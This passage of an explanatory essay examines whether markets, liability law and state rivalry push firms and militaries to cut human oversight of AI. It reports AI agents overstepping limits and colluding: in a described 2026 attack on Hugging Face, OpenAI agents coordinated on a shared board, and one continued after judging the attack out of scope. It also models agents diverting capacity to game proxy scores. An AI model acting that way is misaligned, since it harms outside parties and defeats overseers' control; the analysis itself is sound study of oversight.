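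His remedy requires that farmers can see one another's principles and that production stays spread among many farmers. Brokers who wanted to avoid automatic lenders would likewise need to know whether a lender's officers really read the applications, and have enough other lenders to deal with.

Chassang sees an early form of this evolution in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents passed techniques and aims to one another through a shared message board, though they apparently did not make full copies of themselves. One agent posted a mistaken account of how their task was scored, and its successors accepted it. Another judged that the task was impossible and the attack outside its scope, but continued, citing "peers doing it". At least one refused, calling the attack "clearly unethical".

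## Failures that punish delegating too much

A lender that uses AI instead of loan officers may grow faster for years and then fail in a week because the AI makes a mistake that officers would have caught. Competition would remove the firms that delegated too much, and careful rivals would take over their customers. How well this works depends on how often such failures happen and whether they hit one firm at a time or all at once.

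Suppose that removing oversight adds 5 percent a year to a firm's growth but brings a yearly chance *p* of ruin. If many firms do this and fail independently of one another, their combined size changes each year, relative to that of the careful firms, by a factor of

1.05 × (1 − *p*)

At a risk of 2 percent, the factor is 1.029, so the delegators gain market share despite their failures. At 8 percent, it is 0.966, and they lose share. The break-even risk is about 4.8 percent. Both changes are slow. Delegators who start with half the market have 57 percent of it after a decade at the lower risk, and 41 percent at the higher one.

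Now suppose that all the delegators rely on the same AI system, so that a single fault would ruin them all. If the chance of this is 2 percent a year, there is an 82 percent chance that a decade passes without it. During that decade the careful firms fall from half the market to 38 percent, or to 22 percent if 5 percent of them also copy their rivals each year. The fault would probably occur eventually, but it would take about 35 years for the odds of it to pass even, and by then the careful firms would have only about 2 percent of the market if that copying continued. Even at a risk of 8 percent a year, there is a 43 percent chance that a decade passes without the fault.

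Managers would also find it hard to learn how large a shared risk is. If 100 firms each have an independent 2 percent risk of failing in a given year, about two fail every year and the others can see it. If the risk is shared, the chance of a decade without a failure is 90 percent when the yearly risk is 1 percent and 82 percent when it is 2 percent, so ten good years barely help managers tell the two risks apart.

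### A loss that all firms share

Markets may also restrain AI agents before any firm fails. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, works out how far prices could restrain them.

Each firm in his model gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity, *A*. The agent puts some of it into useful work and diverts the rest, *b*, to the unauthorised task, which raises a proxy score such as a test result. The owner knows that the agent is tempted to do this, but can't enforce how it uses the capacity or reverse what it has already done. The agent chooses *b* to maximise

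*m* × Π(*A* − *b*) + ψ × log(1 + *b*/*b*₀)

Here Π is the firm's profit, which depends on the capacity left for useful work, and *m* is the share of that profit the firm can expect to keep. The agent puts weight ψ on its score, and *b*₀ determines how quickly further diversion stops raising the score. The agent diverts capacity until the last unit adds as much to its score as it would have added to expected profit. In Pinter's illustration, the first unit diverted gains the agent 0.23 through its score and loses it 0.20 in expected profit, so it diverts a little. If ψ were about an eighth lower, doing only useful work would be stable, even though the agent would still care about its score.

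Scarcity and falling wages both make useful work more profitable, which draws agents back to it. In Pinter's illustration, if every agent halved its useful work, an extra unit of that work would bring in 59 percent more profit at unchanged wages and 74 percent more after wages fell.

The risk of a shared loss weakens this discipline. Pinter had in mind the attack on Hugging Face and faults that spread through shared computer systems. The chance of a loss is 1 − e^(−ξ*X*), where *X* is the total capacity diverted and ξ determines how dangerous diversion is. A higher chance of a loss lowers *m* but not the agents' scores, so the agents divert more.

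This feedback can produce several equilibria from the same starting conditions. Pinter's illustration assumes that a loss destroys 99 percent of output and sets ξ at 5. If agents divert about 3 percent of capacity, the chance of a loss is 14 percent, and useful work remains attractive. If they divert about 87 percent, a loss is almost certain. Firms can then expect to keep only about 2 percent of their profits, so agents have little reason to earn any, and diverting capacity brings about the loss they expected. A third equilibrium, at 35 percent, is unstable because small errors in what agents expect would move the economy away from it.

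Owners can also invest too much in AI. Each owner weighs the cost of more capacity against the profit it brings, and takes wages and the shared risk as given. But when all of them expand, wages rise, useful work becomes less profitable, and agents divert more of their capacity. That raises the risk for everyone, which encourages still more diversion. In one example, owners install a capacity of 1, while people would be best off with about 0.86. Pinter proves that a small cut in capacity by all firms together helps people whenever agents divert some capacity and the feedback from risk is not too strong.

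With two industries, the result can reverse. If makers of consumer devices expand, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, which draws the agents in software firms back to useful work. Pinter tried 27 combinations of the weights that agents put on their scores, and in 25 of them people gained from a small expansion in one of the two industries.

In Pinter's model, owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for bad work. Without a shared risk, owners would buy slightly too much verification, because they don't allow for the rise in wages when everyone's agents do more useful work. With a shared risk, the benefits of verification to other firms may or may not outweigh this effect. But if all firms moved a little money from computing capacity to verification, people would be better off. This supports the competition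 argument's claim that firms can end up with too little control over AI, although nobody in the model is trying to get ahead of a rival.

A loss restrains the agents only temporarily. In a multi-period version of the model, Pinter follows an economy that loses 20 percent of its income once. People save less, so AI capacity falls by 20 percent in the next period. Useful work becomes scarcer and more valuable, and the chance of another loss drops from 4.88 to 2.97 percent. Then saving rebuilds the capacity and the risk climbs again. Nobody in this economy learns from the loss or changes how they supervise their agents.

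Pinter had no data on how much capacity real agents divert, so he asked versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok for estimates. Each gave three assessments of an imagined population of 10,000 software firms over one year. With their central values, agents divert between 1 and 7 percent of capacity, the yearly chance of a shared loss is between 0.1 and 1.3 percent, and there is only one equilibrium. The shared risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

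These reassuring results are weak evidence. The AI models were guessing how AI agents behave, and Pinter notes that low diversion was largely their assumption rather than a result of the model. They also supplied 36 scenarios, two of which imply yearly chances of loss of about 68 and 83 percent. Pinter could produce three equilibria again by combining values from within the ranges in one response.

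### Firms that paid for their mistakes

Firms have lost large sums when automated decisions went wrong. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after its conventional, non-AI software traded out of control for about 45 minutes. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the SEC, the stock-market regulator, describes how a technician forgot to copy new code to one of eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check. An old program on that server then sent out orders without registering that other traders had already filled them, turning 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

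Knight's staff were on the loop, but they had almost no real control. Before trading began, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic warnings, did not show the limits they were supposed to enforce, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the software kept trading beyond it.

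The missing controls would barely have slowed Knight down. A second technician would have checked the code before the launch, without delaying any trades, and software could have applied the limit. An SEC rule already required brokers to have automatic limits of this kind. Knight therefore looks more like a firm that neglected easy precautions than one that competition had forced to give them up.

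Knight bore most of the cost itself. Its trades moved the prices of dozens of stocks by more than 5 percent, which hurt some traders and helped others. According to Finextra, a group of investors saved Knight from bankruptcy, and it later merged with Getco, another trading company. Knight settled with the SEC for $12 million, less than 3 percent of its trading losses.

Zillow, an American property website, made its mistakes more slowly. It bought homes directly from their owners and resold them, so it had to forecast each resale price. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, as Michigan Public (2021) reported. Zillow Group (2021) then reduced the stated value of its homes by about $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. That is about $31,000 for each home it had bought that quarter. It expected to lose another $240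 million to $265 million in the next quarter. It closed the home-buying business and cut about 25% of its staff, some 1,600 people.

The company itself survived, with $3.2 billion in cash and investments and a profitable main internet business. Its managers gave up the practice before it could ruin the firm, which is a milder form of selection than bankruptcy.

The failure of Zillow's home-buying business is weaker evidence about human oversight than it may seem. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of house prices. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* quotes a second reason, that the business would have needed too much capital to become consistently profitable. Neither stated reason was a lack of human review. A competitor could reasonably conclude that it needed better forecasts or fewer houses, rather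 than more people to check each offer.

Other firms have gone back to using people after much smaller problems. Klarna, a Swedish payments company that had relied heavily on an AI assistant for customer service, began recruiting people for that work again in 2025, after its chief executive conceded that quality had suffered. Customers notice poor service at once, so a firm can correct it long before its survival is at stake. Amazon has also reportedly added human control by requiring senior approval of AI-assisted changes, but The Straits Times does not give the reason for the rule, so it may not have been a response to failure.

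These cases are well known because something went wrong or a company changed course. Firms that delegated just as much without trouble rarely make the news. The cases therefore show that failures can be expensive, but they can't be used to estimate *p*, which determines whether delegators become more or less common.

### When outsiders bear the harm

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 hurt a company that had not delegated anything to the agents responsible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were on a shared message board, although they were supposed to work in isolation. About 700 of them went on to take part in the attack. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research and took no payment from OpenAI for the work.

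Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the AI models it offers to the public. Hugging Face had to detect, stop and investigate the attack, and it went to the police without knowing who was responsible. Five days after Hugging Face made the breach public, OpenAI announced that its models were behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Fortune (2026) reported that by late July, OpenAI had found four other services that its agents had breached.

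OpenAI was also harmed, though less directly. It tightened its controls, in its own words, "at the cost of research velocity", and later paused some training. Fortune described the affair as a public-relations crisis that was costing OpenAI millions, and expected it to affect the company's IPO price. Most of this harm arose because people knew the agents were OpenAI's. If the source had remained unknown, Hugging Face would have suffered the same intrusion without any damage to OpenAI's reputation.

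The damage was also mild compared with what the agents might have done. One of the investigators wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the incident was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". If that is right, people cannot count on small failures to teach them how much oversight they need before a large one happens.

### When failure restrains delegation

Failures do the most to limit delegation when losses are frequent, people can trace them to the missing oversight, the firm that delegated bears them, and careful rivals survive them.

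The frequency of failures matters because managers respond to losses they have seen. A firm that lost 8 percent of its size to small mistakes every year would do as badly, on average, as one that had an 8 percent chance of ruin each year. But the first firm's managers would know within a year that something was wrong, while the second firm might report excellent results until it failed.

People learn little from even a visible loss if they misread its cause. Zillow's competitors could blame its forecasts, and a bank whose automatic loans go bad in a recession can blame the recession. A firm can also blame the wrong person. The Straits Times cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who in 2019 described the human in an automated system as a "moral crumple zone", because that person may take the blame for a fault in the system as a whole. If managers dismiss the employee who was supposed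 to be watching, they may leave the system unchanged.

If other people bear the loss, delegation can spread even when it destroys more than it creates. If investors rescued half of the ruined firms in the first example and let them carry on as before, an 8 percent risk of failure would become a 4 percent risk of disappearing. That is below the break-even point of 4.8 percent, so the delegators would grow again. Delegation can also spread this way when it harms customers or bystanders, unless they can make the firm pay compensation.

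Careful firms also need to fare better in the failure than the others. In Pinter's model they don't, because a shared loss cuts every firm's income by the same fraction, however well its own agents behaved. An owner who had paid for more verification would be no better able to expand afterwards. A failure that ruined only the delegators would favour the careful firms, provided enough of them were left to serve the customers.

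Finally, survivors tend to adopt the cheapest precaution that would have prevented the loss, and that may not require more human work. At Knight, a limit set by people and enforced by a machine would have prevented most of the damage without anyone having to approve trades.

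## Liability and the demand for a human signature

A lender may lose nothing when its AI overcharges some borrowers. The law can change that by making the lender compensate them, or by requiring a person to review the AI's decisions before the lender acts on them. Either approach reduces what a firm gains by dismissing its reviewers.

Suppose a review takes six minutes and costs $4. Without it, the AI wrongs one borrower in 1,000, and the law entitles each of them to $10,000, so the lender can expect to pay $10 per application. If loan officers catch 60 percent of the mistakes, each $4 review saves the lender $6. In general, review pays for itself when

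*q* × *k* × *d* × *H* > *w*

Here *q* is the chance of a harmful mistake, *k* the share of those mistakes that reviewers catch, *d* the chance that the firm has to pay for a mistake, *H* the compensation and *w* the cost of a review. In this example, *d* has to be above two thirds. Many borrowers never learn that a machine overcharged them, and others decide that a lawsuit isn't worth the trouble.

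| | Review saves | Review costs |
|---|---|---|
| Every victim gets compensation | $6.00 | $4 |
| One victim in three gets compensation | $2.00 | $4 |
| All do, but an insurer pays 90 percent | $0.60 | $4 |

A court could make up for the missing claims by tripling the damages. An insurer could restore the incentive by charging lenders without officers a higher premium, but it would need to know how much difference the officers make. Some insurers would rather not cover the risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, has offered them optional wording that excludes claims arising from generative AI. An exclusion makes the firm bear the whole loss. This gives a wealthy firm more reason to be careful but may leave a poor firm's victims with nothing.

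Limited liability weakens the incentive most when the possible damage is greatest. Suppose a company worth $200 million runs an AI system with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $10 billion of damage. If human approval halved this chance, it would save the public $5 million a year on average, but it would save the owners only $100,000, because they can't lose more than the company is worth. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof".

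### Making firms pay

Air Canada tried to avoid liability for what its chatbot told a customer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the page it linked to ruled out applications after the trip. In the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

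If only one misled customer in ten went to a tribunal, a mistake like this would cost about C$81 on average. That hardly justifies having an employee check every answer, though it is a reason to correct the chatbot, which an Air Canada representative had said the company would do.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), treats software and AI systems as products and applies to those that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove that a product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that anyone was careless, as The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become a "Product"* (2026) explains. A human inspector's signature is therefore not a defence in itself.

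EU countries have to write the Directive into their own laws. In September, Baird (2026) counted three that had finished and twelve with draft legislation. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). In Britain, the Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on a similar change.

But the Directive does little for borrowers. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. It also applies mainly to those who make or supply the AI, whereas a borrower's complaint is usually against the lender that uses it. Such claims depend on national law.

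The European Commission proposed separate rules on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the European Parliament split over the subject in October. Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, said that the EU already had a full rulebook in its AI Act.

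Italy has acted on its own. Since 30 September 2026, its courts have been able to order a company to disclose its AI system's logs and its arrangements for human oversight, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. If claimants show that a company broke the AI Act, the court now presumes that the breach caused their loss unless the company proves otherwise. Claimants can also sue the company's insurer directly, up to the limits of the policy. These changes raise *d*. Italy has also made it a crime to intentionally omit legally required human oversight of a high-risk system, if the omission endangers life or safety.

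### Requiring a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender can still automate the decision if the applicant explicitly consents or a contract makes it necessary, but the applicant can then demand that a person intervene. The automatic lender could therefore comply by keeping a few loan officers to handle appeals.

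The European digital-rights group EDRi (2026) objected to a Commission proposal to replace the prohibition in Article 22 with a looser rule. A draft compromise among member states left out that change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

The AI Act goes into more detail. Under the European Commission's text of Article 14, people who oversee a high-risk system, such as one used for credit scoring or hiring, must be able to interpret its output, override it and stop the system. They must also remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to over-rely on a machine. But the EU has postponed these duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

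California's governor signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, the law bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone. An employer that "primarily relies" on such a system must have a person corroborate the result, and can't use a result the person finds inaccurate or misleading, according to the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. Another California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*.

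SB 947 sets a penalty of $500 per violation. If corroborating a dismissal takes a manager two hours at $50 an hour, skipping the work saves $100. The penalty alone outweighs that saving only if the chance of paying it is above 20 percent. Public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages, which may worry employers more. Legislators removed a clause that would have let workers themselves sue for damages, as the drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show.

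The final version also changed what the reviewer has to do. An earlier version required an "independent investigation", according to a California Legislature analysis. The final version lets the reviewer check the result against the same data the system used. A manager who does that might notice a miscalculation, but would probably miss that an employee's output fell because a machine broke down if nobody had recorded the fault.

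### A signature without control

A law that requires a human signature does not necessarily keep humans in control. Suppose every lender must have a person sign each loan. One lender gives its officers six minutes per loan and needs 125 of them to handle 10,000 loans a day. Its rival gives its clerks six seconds and needs three. Both comply with the law, but the rival spends about 7 cents per loan on review instead of $4, so competition still favors the lender whose reviewers do the least.

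Something similar may already have happened in American health insurance, where many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of the process.

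A nominal reviewer may be worse than none if they become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for an automated system's faults. Elish argued that this happened to the operators in the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, although they had shared control with complex automated systems. If a lender can blame the clerk who signed, it may pay less for its AI's mistakes than if nobody had signed, in which case the law would reward lenders for keeping human control nominal.

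Ben Green reached a similar conclusion about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to do things that evidence shows they can't do reliably, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes. He argued that the policies therefore gave faulty algorithms undeserved legitimacy. Green proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that it is suitable and produce evidence that the planned oversight works.

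Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), point out that the law often takes people out of the loop as well as putting them in. American law exempts some medical software from regulation as a device if a doctor can independently review the basis for its advice, which encourages its makers to keep a doctor involved. But it also requires many railways to install equipment that stops a train when its driver fails to. Crootof and colleagues warn against adding a person merely because people are good at what machines are bad at, since the combination can fail in ways that neither would alone. They want lawmakers to decide what the person is for, because someone who is there to catch errors needs different powers from someone who is there to explain a decision or treat an applicant with dignity.

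These criticisms apply most strongly to rules that require only a person's presence. Article 14 requires more, and European data-protection authorities have long held that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement under Article 22. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that an automated credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, so a lender can't count on a clerk's signature to avoid Article 22.

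### Telling a review from a rubber stamp

To catch mistakes, a reviewer needs enough time to examine the case, information that the AI didn't select, and the authority to refuse without harming their own career. An officer who has to write a page to justify each refusal, but nothing to justify an approval, will learn to approve. Courts could check some of this using records that Italy now lets them demand, such as logs of how long each application stayed open on an officer's screen.

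Refusal rates can help show whether a loan officer is rubber-stamping an AI's approvals, but only alongside the AI's error rate. If 1 percent of the loans the AI approves are bad, an officer who catches 60 percent of those should refuse at least six in every 1,000. That officer would have only about a 0.2 percent chance of approving 1,000 in a row, so doing so would be good evidence of rubber-stamping. If only one loan in 1,000 is bad, an equally careful officer who never refuses a good loan would approve 1,000 in a row 55 percent of the time.

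A regulator could solve this problem by planting bad applications. If it put 50 in an officer's queue, a careful officer would stop about 30, and one who signs everything would stop none. Airport security uses the same method, inserting false images of weapons into X-ray scans to test whether screeners notice them. A law that set a minimum catch rate would make it much harder for a lender to gain by hurrying its reviewers, but it would be expensive to enforce, and lenders might learn to recognise the planted cases.

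### When reviewers add mistakes

Tests like these could also show that the reviewers do harm. Suppose the lender's AI improves until it wrongs only one borrower in 10,000. Officers who catch 60 percent of those mistakes save the lender an average of 60 cents per application. If they also introduce a mistake in one application out of 5,000, with the same $10,000 of compensation, that costs the lender an average of $2 per application. The lender would be paying $4 for a review that raises its expected compensation by $1.40, so liability would give it another reason to dismiss its officers.

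Courts could push firms the same way under ordinary negligence law, which asks whether a firm took reasonable care. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, though few tugs carried them. Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau, in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), expect malpractice law to develop similarly. Once machines diagnose a disease better than doctors do, a hospital that relies on its doctors may be liable for their mistakes. Froomkin and colleagues fear that hospitals would then lose the doctors who could notice the machines' mistakes, and propose changing the law to keep doctors meaningfully involved.

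Laws such as Article 22 and SB 947 would keep a person involved in some of these decisions even if that made the decisions less accurate. Lawmakers may accept the loss of accuracy because someone who loses a job or a loan can explain their circumstances to a person. But firms lobbying for repeal could then cite both lower costs and better results.

A firm that dismisses its reviewers because of liability still has to pay for what its AI does, so it has good reason to keep the power to stop the system, limit it and change its aims. Liability can therefore encourage a firm to delegate execution while discouraging it from giving up control. The reason to keep control weakens when the potential damage exceeds what the firm could pay. Ordinary error rates are also least informative about such damage, because a reviewer's record on thousands of routine loans is little evidence of how that reviewer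 would handle the one decision that could ruin a bank.

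## Rivalry between states

A government could order both lenders to keep their loan officers, but states have no government above them. A state that falls too far behind its rivals may lose a war and disappear. Many writers therefore treat rivalry between states as the hardest case for human control.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the standard account of this pressure in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), which borrows from economists' theory of the firm. Nobody protects a state, so it has to look after itself. If some states do well, the others imitate them or fall behind. Waltz thought this was why the armed forces of great powers are so similar. One of his examples is Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who argued around 1900 that Germany could challenge Britain at sea only with a battleship fleet like Britain's.

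Germany built the fleet Tirpitz wanted but gained little from it. The fleet alarmed the British, who moved closer to France and Russia, and it spent most of the First World War in port. States can evidently imitate a rival without gaining much.

Waltz did not think states die often. He said firms die far more often, and that he would bet on even Uganda outlasting companies such as Ford and IBM.

### How often states disappear

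In *State Death* (2007), Tanisha Fazal counted the states that had died, which she defines as formally losing control of foreign policy to another state. About a third of the states that have existed since 1816 have died, roughly three quarters of them violently. Before 1945, one died every three years on average. Conquest has been rare since then. North Vietnam absorbed South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990 but held it for only seven months.

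Fazal found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals as Poland did in 1939, were especially likely to die. Better weapons may not save a state from its location, so selection against backward armies doesn't fully explain even the deaths before 1945. She attributes much of the change since 1945 to a norm against conquest, which the United States supported. That norm is a form of coordination between rivals, though a state can still defy it on a large scale, as Russia did by invading Ukraine.

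A state that insisted on human approval for its weapons would therefore probably survive, but it could still lose battles, territory or allies. Its leaders are in more danger than the state, because countries that no longer annex their enemies still sometimes overthrow enemy governments, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. Leaders also can't safely wait for a defeat to find out whether a rival's weapons are better, so they may copy a rival because they fear what it has or might have in ten years.

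American military planners already reason this way, based on what they predict rivals will do rather than on a lost battle. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, says that the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine states that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". At present a person in the loop initiates each action, but the planners expect AI to initiate some actions in future while people on the loop monitor it.

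### Weapons that leave only seconds

A sea-skimming missile comes over a ship's horizon roughly 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second it arrives in 83 seconds, and at 900 metres a second in 28. Navies therefore use guns such as the American Phalanx, which can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself once the crew switches it to automatic. Patriot, an American land-based air-defence system, also has an automatic mode.

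During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In March, one battery's computer classified a returning British Tornado as a missile homing in on its radar. British investigators found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen. In April, another battery mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former soldier who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready without realising that the system was in automatic mode. The system fired once the launchers were ready, killing the pilot.

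So a person approved only one of the two mistakes. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that coalition aircraft had made 41,000 flights in about a month. The Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very small error rate was likely to get somebody killed, and the Board recommended giving operators more control.

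Whether an automatic response is worthwhile depends on how often alarms are false and how much harm a false one does. Let *q* be the chance that an alarm is real, *G* what a state saves by responding at once instead of after a person has checked, and *C* the harm from acting on a false alarm that the person would have caught. Responding automatically is better if

*q* × *G* > (1 − *q*) × *C*

If only one alarm in 100 is real, automatic fire makes sense only when the benefit of responding automatically to a real alarm (*G*) is more than 99 times the harm of responding to a false one (*C*). It makes sense for a warship that is under missile attack and far from friendly aircraft, because most alarms are real and a false one may only waste ammunition. It was harder to justify over Iraq, where nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

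Rivalry only partly explains these weapons. A navy needs automatic guns because missiles are fast, and an enemy missile is just as fast when a person has approved its launch. If two navies agreed to keep people in the loop, both would be worse defended unless they also gave up the missiles. Under competitive compulsion, by contrast, each side would keep oversight if the other did.

The drone war in Ukraine fits the competition argument better, because each army constantly adapts to the other. Pilots steer small explosive drones by video, and jamming often cuts the link as a drone nears its target. Developers responded with software that follows a target once the pilot has marked it. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, and the pilot may be unable to call it off during that time.

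The claimed advantage is large. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, wrote in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from between 10 and 20 percent to between 70 and 80 percent. Max Makarchuk of Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that supports weapons developers, told Reuters in 2024 that most units hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time and that AI could raise this to about 80 percent. Raising the hit rate from 15 to 75 percent would reduce the average number of drones an army needs for each hit from nearly seven to 1.3.

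Makarchuk was making a forecast, and his job was to promote such technology. Bondar's figures also did not come from a controlled comparison in which the same pilots attacked similar targets with and without the software. The two starting points differ by more than a factor of two, so even if the software does help, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Pilots can also defeat jamming without giving up control. Since 2024, both armies have used drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them to carry video and commands. The fibre adds weight, limits the drone's range and sometimes snags, but radio jammers can't block its signal. An army that valued human control enough could rely more on these drones and accept their drawbacks.

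An army delegates little when it uses terminal guidance, because a person still chooses the target. An artillery crew can't call back a shell either, though it may be in the air for a minute. The army delegates much more to a drone that searches an area and picks its own target. Activists say that armies have used drones capable of striking independently in some cases but have not deployed them widely, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack.

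### A thousand targets in a day

Commanders who choose targets from a list usually have more time than a Patriot crew, and AI can add targets to the list in that time. The US military used AI from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, to find and destroy nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran in 2026. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* attributes this figure to the Washington Post.

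A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but each could have received more attention than that, because many people can check targets at once and planners can prepare some before a war begins. If checking a target took one person an hour, 42 people on duty at all times could have checked them all. The United States could easily staff that. A queue for human review, like the lender's, becomes a serious obstacle only when few people have the necessary knowledge or authority, or when a target will soon move.

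A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. But a person can approve a strike without reviewing it carefully. According to a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, some militaries have cut the time it takes to find and attack a target from hours to minutes or seconds, which leaves the person approving the strike little real control. The new American doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight.

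During the war, a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation. NDTV does not attribute the strike to AI. Several targeting experts hoped more automation would reduce such errors. For instance, software could compare each target with public maps and flag anything odd for a person to check.

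Iran did not force the United States to work at this speed. It is much weaker, and there is no evidence that it was choosing targets faster. Destroying a thousand targets on the first day leaves an enemy less to fight back with on the second, so an attacker has a reason to use AI even against an opponent that has none. Competition with stronger rivals such as China may have led the Pentagon to develop these systems, but it does not explain how quickly commanders used them against Iran.

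### Nuclear launch

Rivalry between states is most dangerous where nuclear weapons are involved, yet the largest nuclear powers have kept people in charge of launching them. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made similar commitments, but Russia has not made one.

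A land-based nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than 15. After officers have detected and assessed an attack, a president may have only a few minutes left to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons in response. If speed alone determined what states automated, they would have automated that decision before target lists.

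The formula for alarms explains why they have not. Every warning of a large nuclear attack has so far been false. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. Even if one such alarm in ten were real, launching immediately would make sense only if the benefit of doing so in a real attack were more than nine times the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

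Deciding quickly is worth far less to a country that can retaliate later. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how states adopted a secure second strike, the assured ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Submarines hidden at sea give a president time to think, because the country can still respond if he or she waits. A state can reduce the performance gap by building weapons that survive an attack, without having to persuade its rival of anything.

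In the 1980s, Soviet engineers feared that an American attack would kill their leaders before anyone could order a response. They considered a fully automatic system, but the system they built, Perimeter, left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker. North Korea, which has a small arsenal and a powerful enemy, passed a law in 2022 that calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. "Automatic" may mean that officers have standing orders to launch, not that a computer launches the missiles.

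These commitments cover the decision to launch but not the information behind it. Fujimoto and Benz note that an American strategy for linking military networks includes nuclear command and control, and that AI would sort and analyse the incoming information. A president with four minutes to decide and an AI's summary to read could have full authority over the decision but control it in name only.

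### When speed harms the faster side

Michael Horowitz, in *When Speed Kills* (2019), argued that weapons able to fight at machine speed could make war more likely. A government that expects to lose very quickly has a stronger reason to strike first. Governments also can't easily tell how autonomous a rival's weapons are, since the difference may be in the software, so they may prepare for a danger that doesn't exist. Horowitz also saw a restraint, since commanders generally don't want weapons they can't predict or control.

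Scharre compares the danger to the stock market's flash crash of 2010. In what he calls a "flash war", two countries' automatic systems might respond to each other before anyone understood what had started the conflict. After the crash, exchanges cancelled some of the trades the next morning, and regulators later added automatic pauses for individual stocks. No regulator can pause a war, and nobody can cancel its results.

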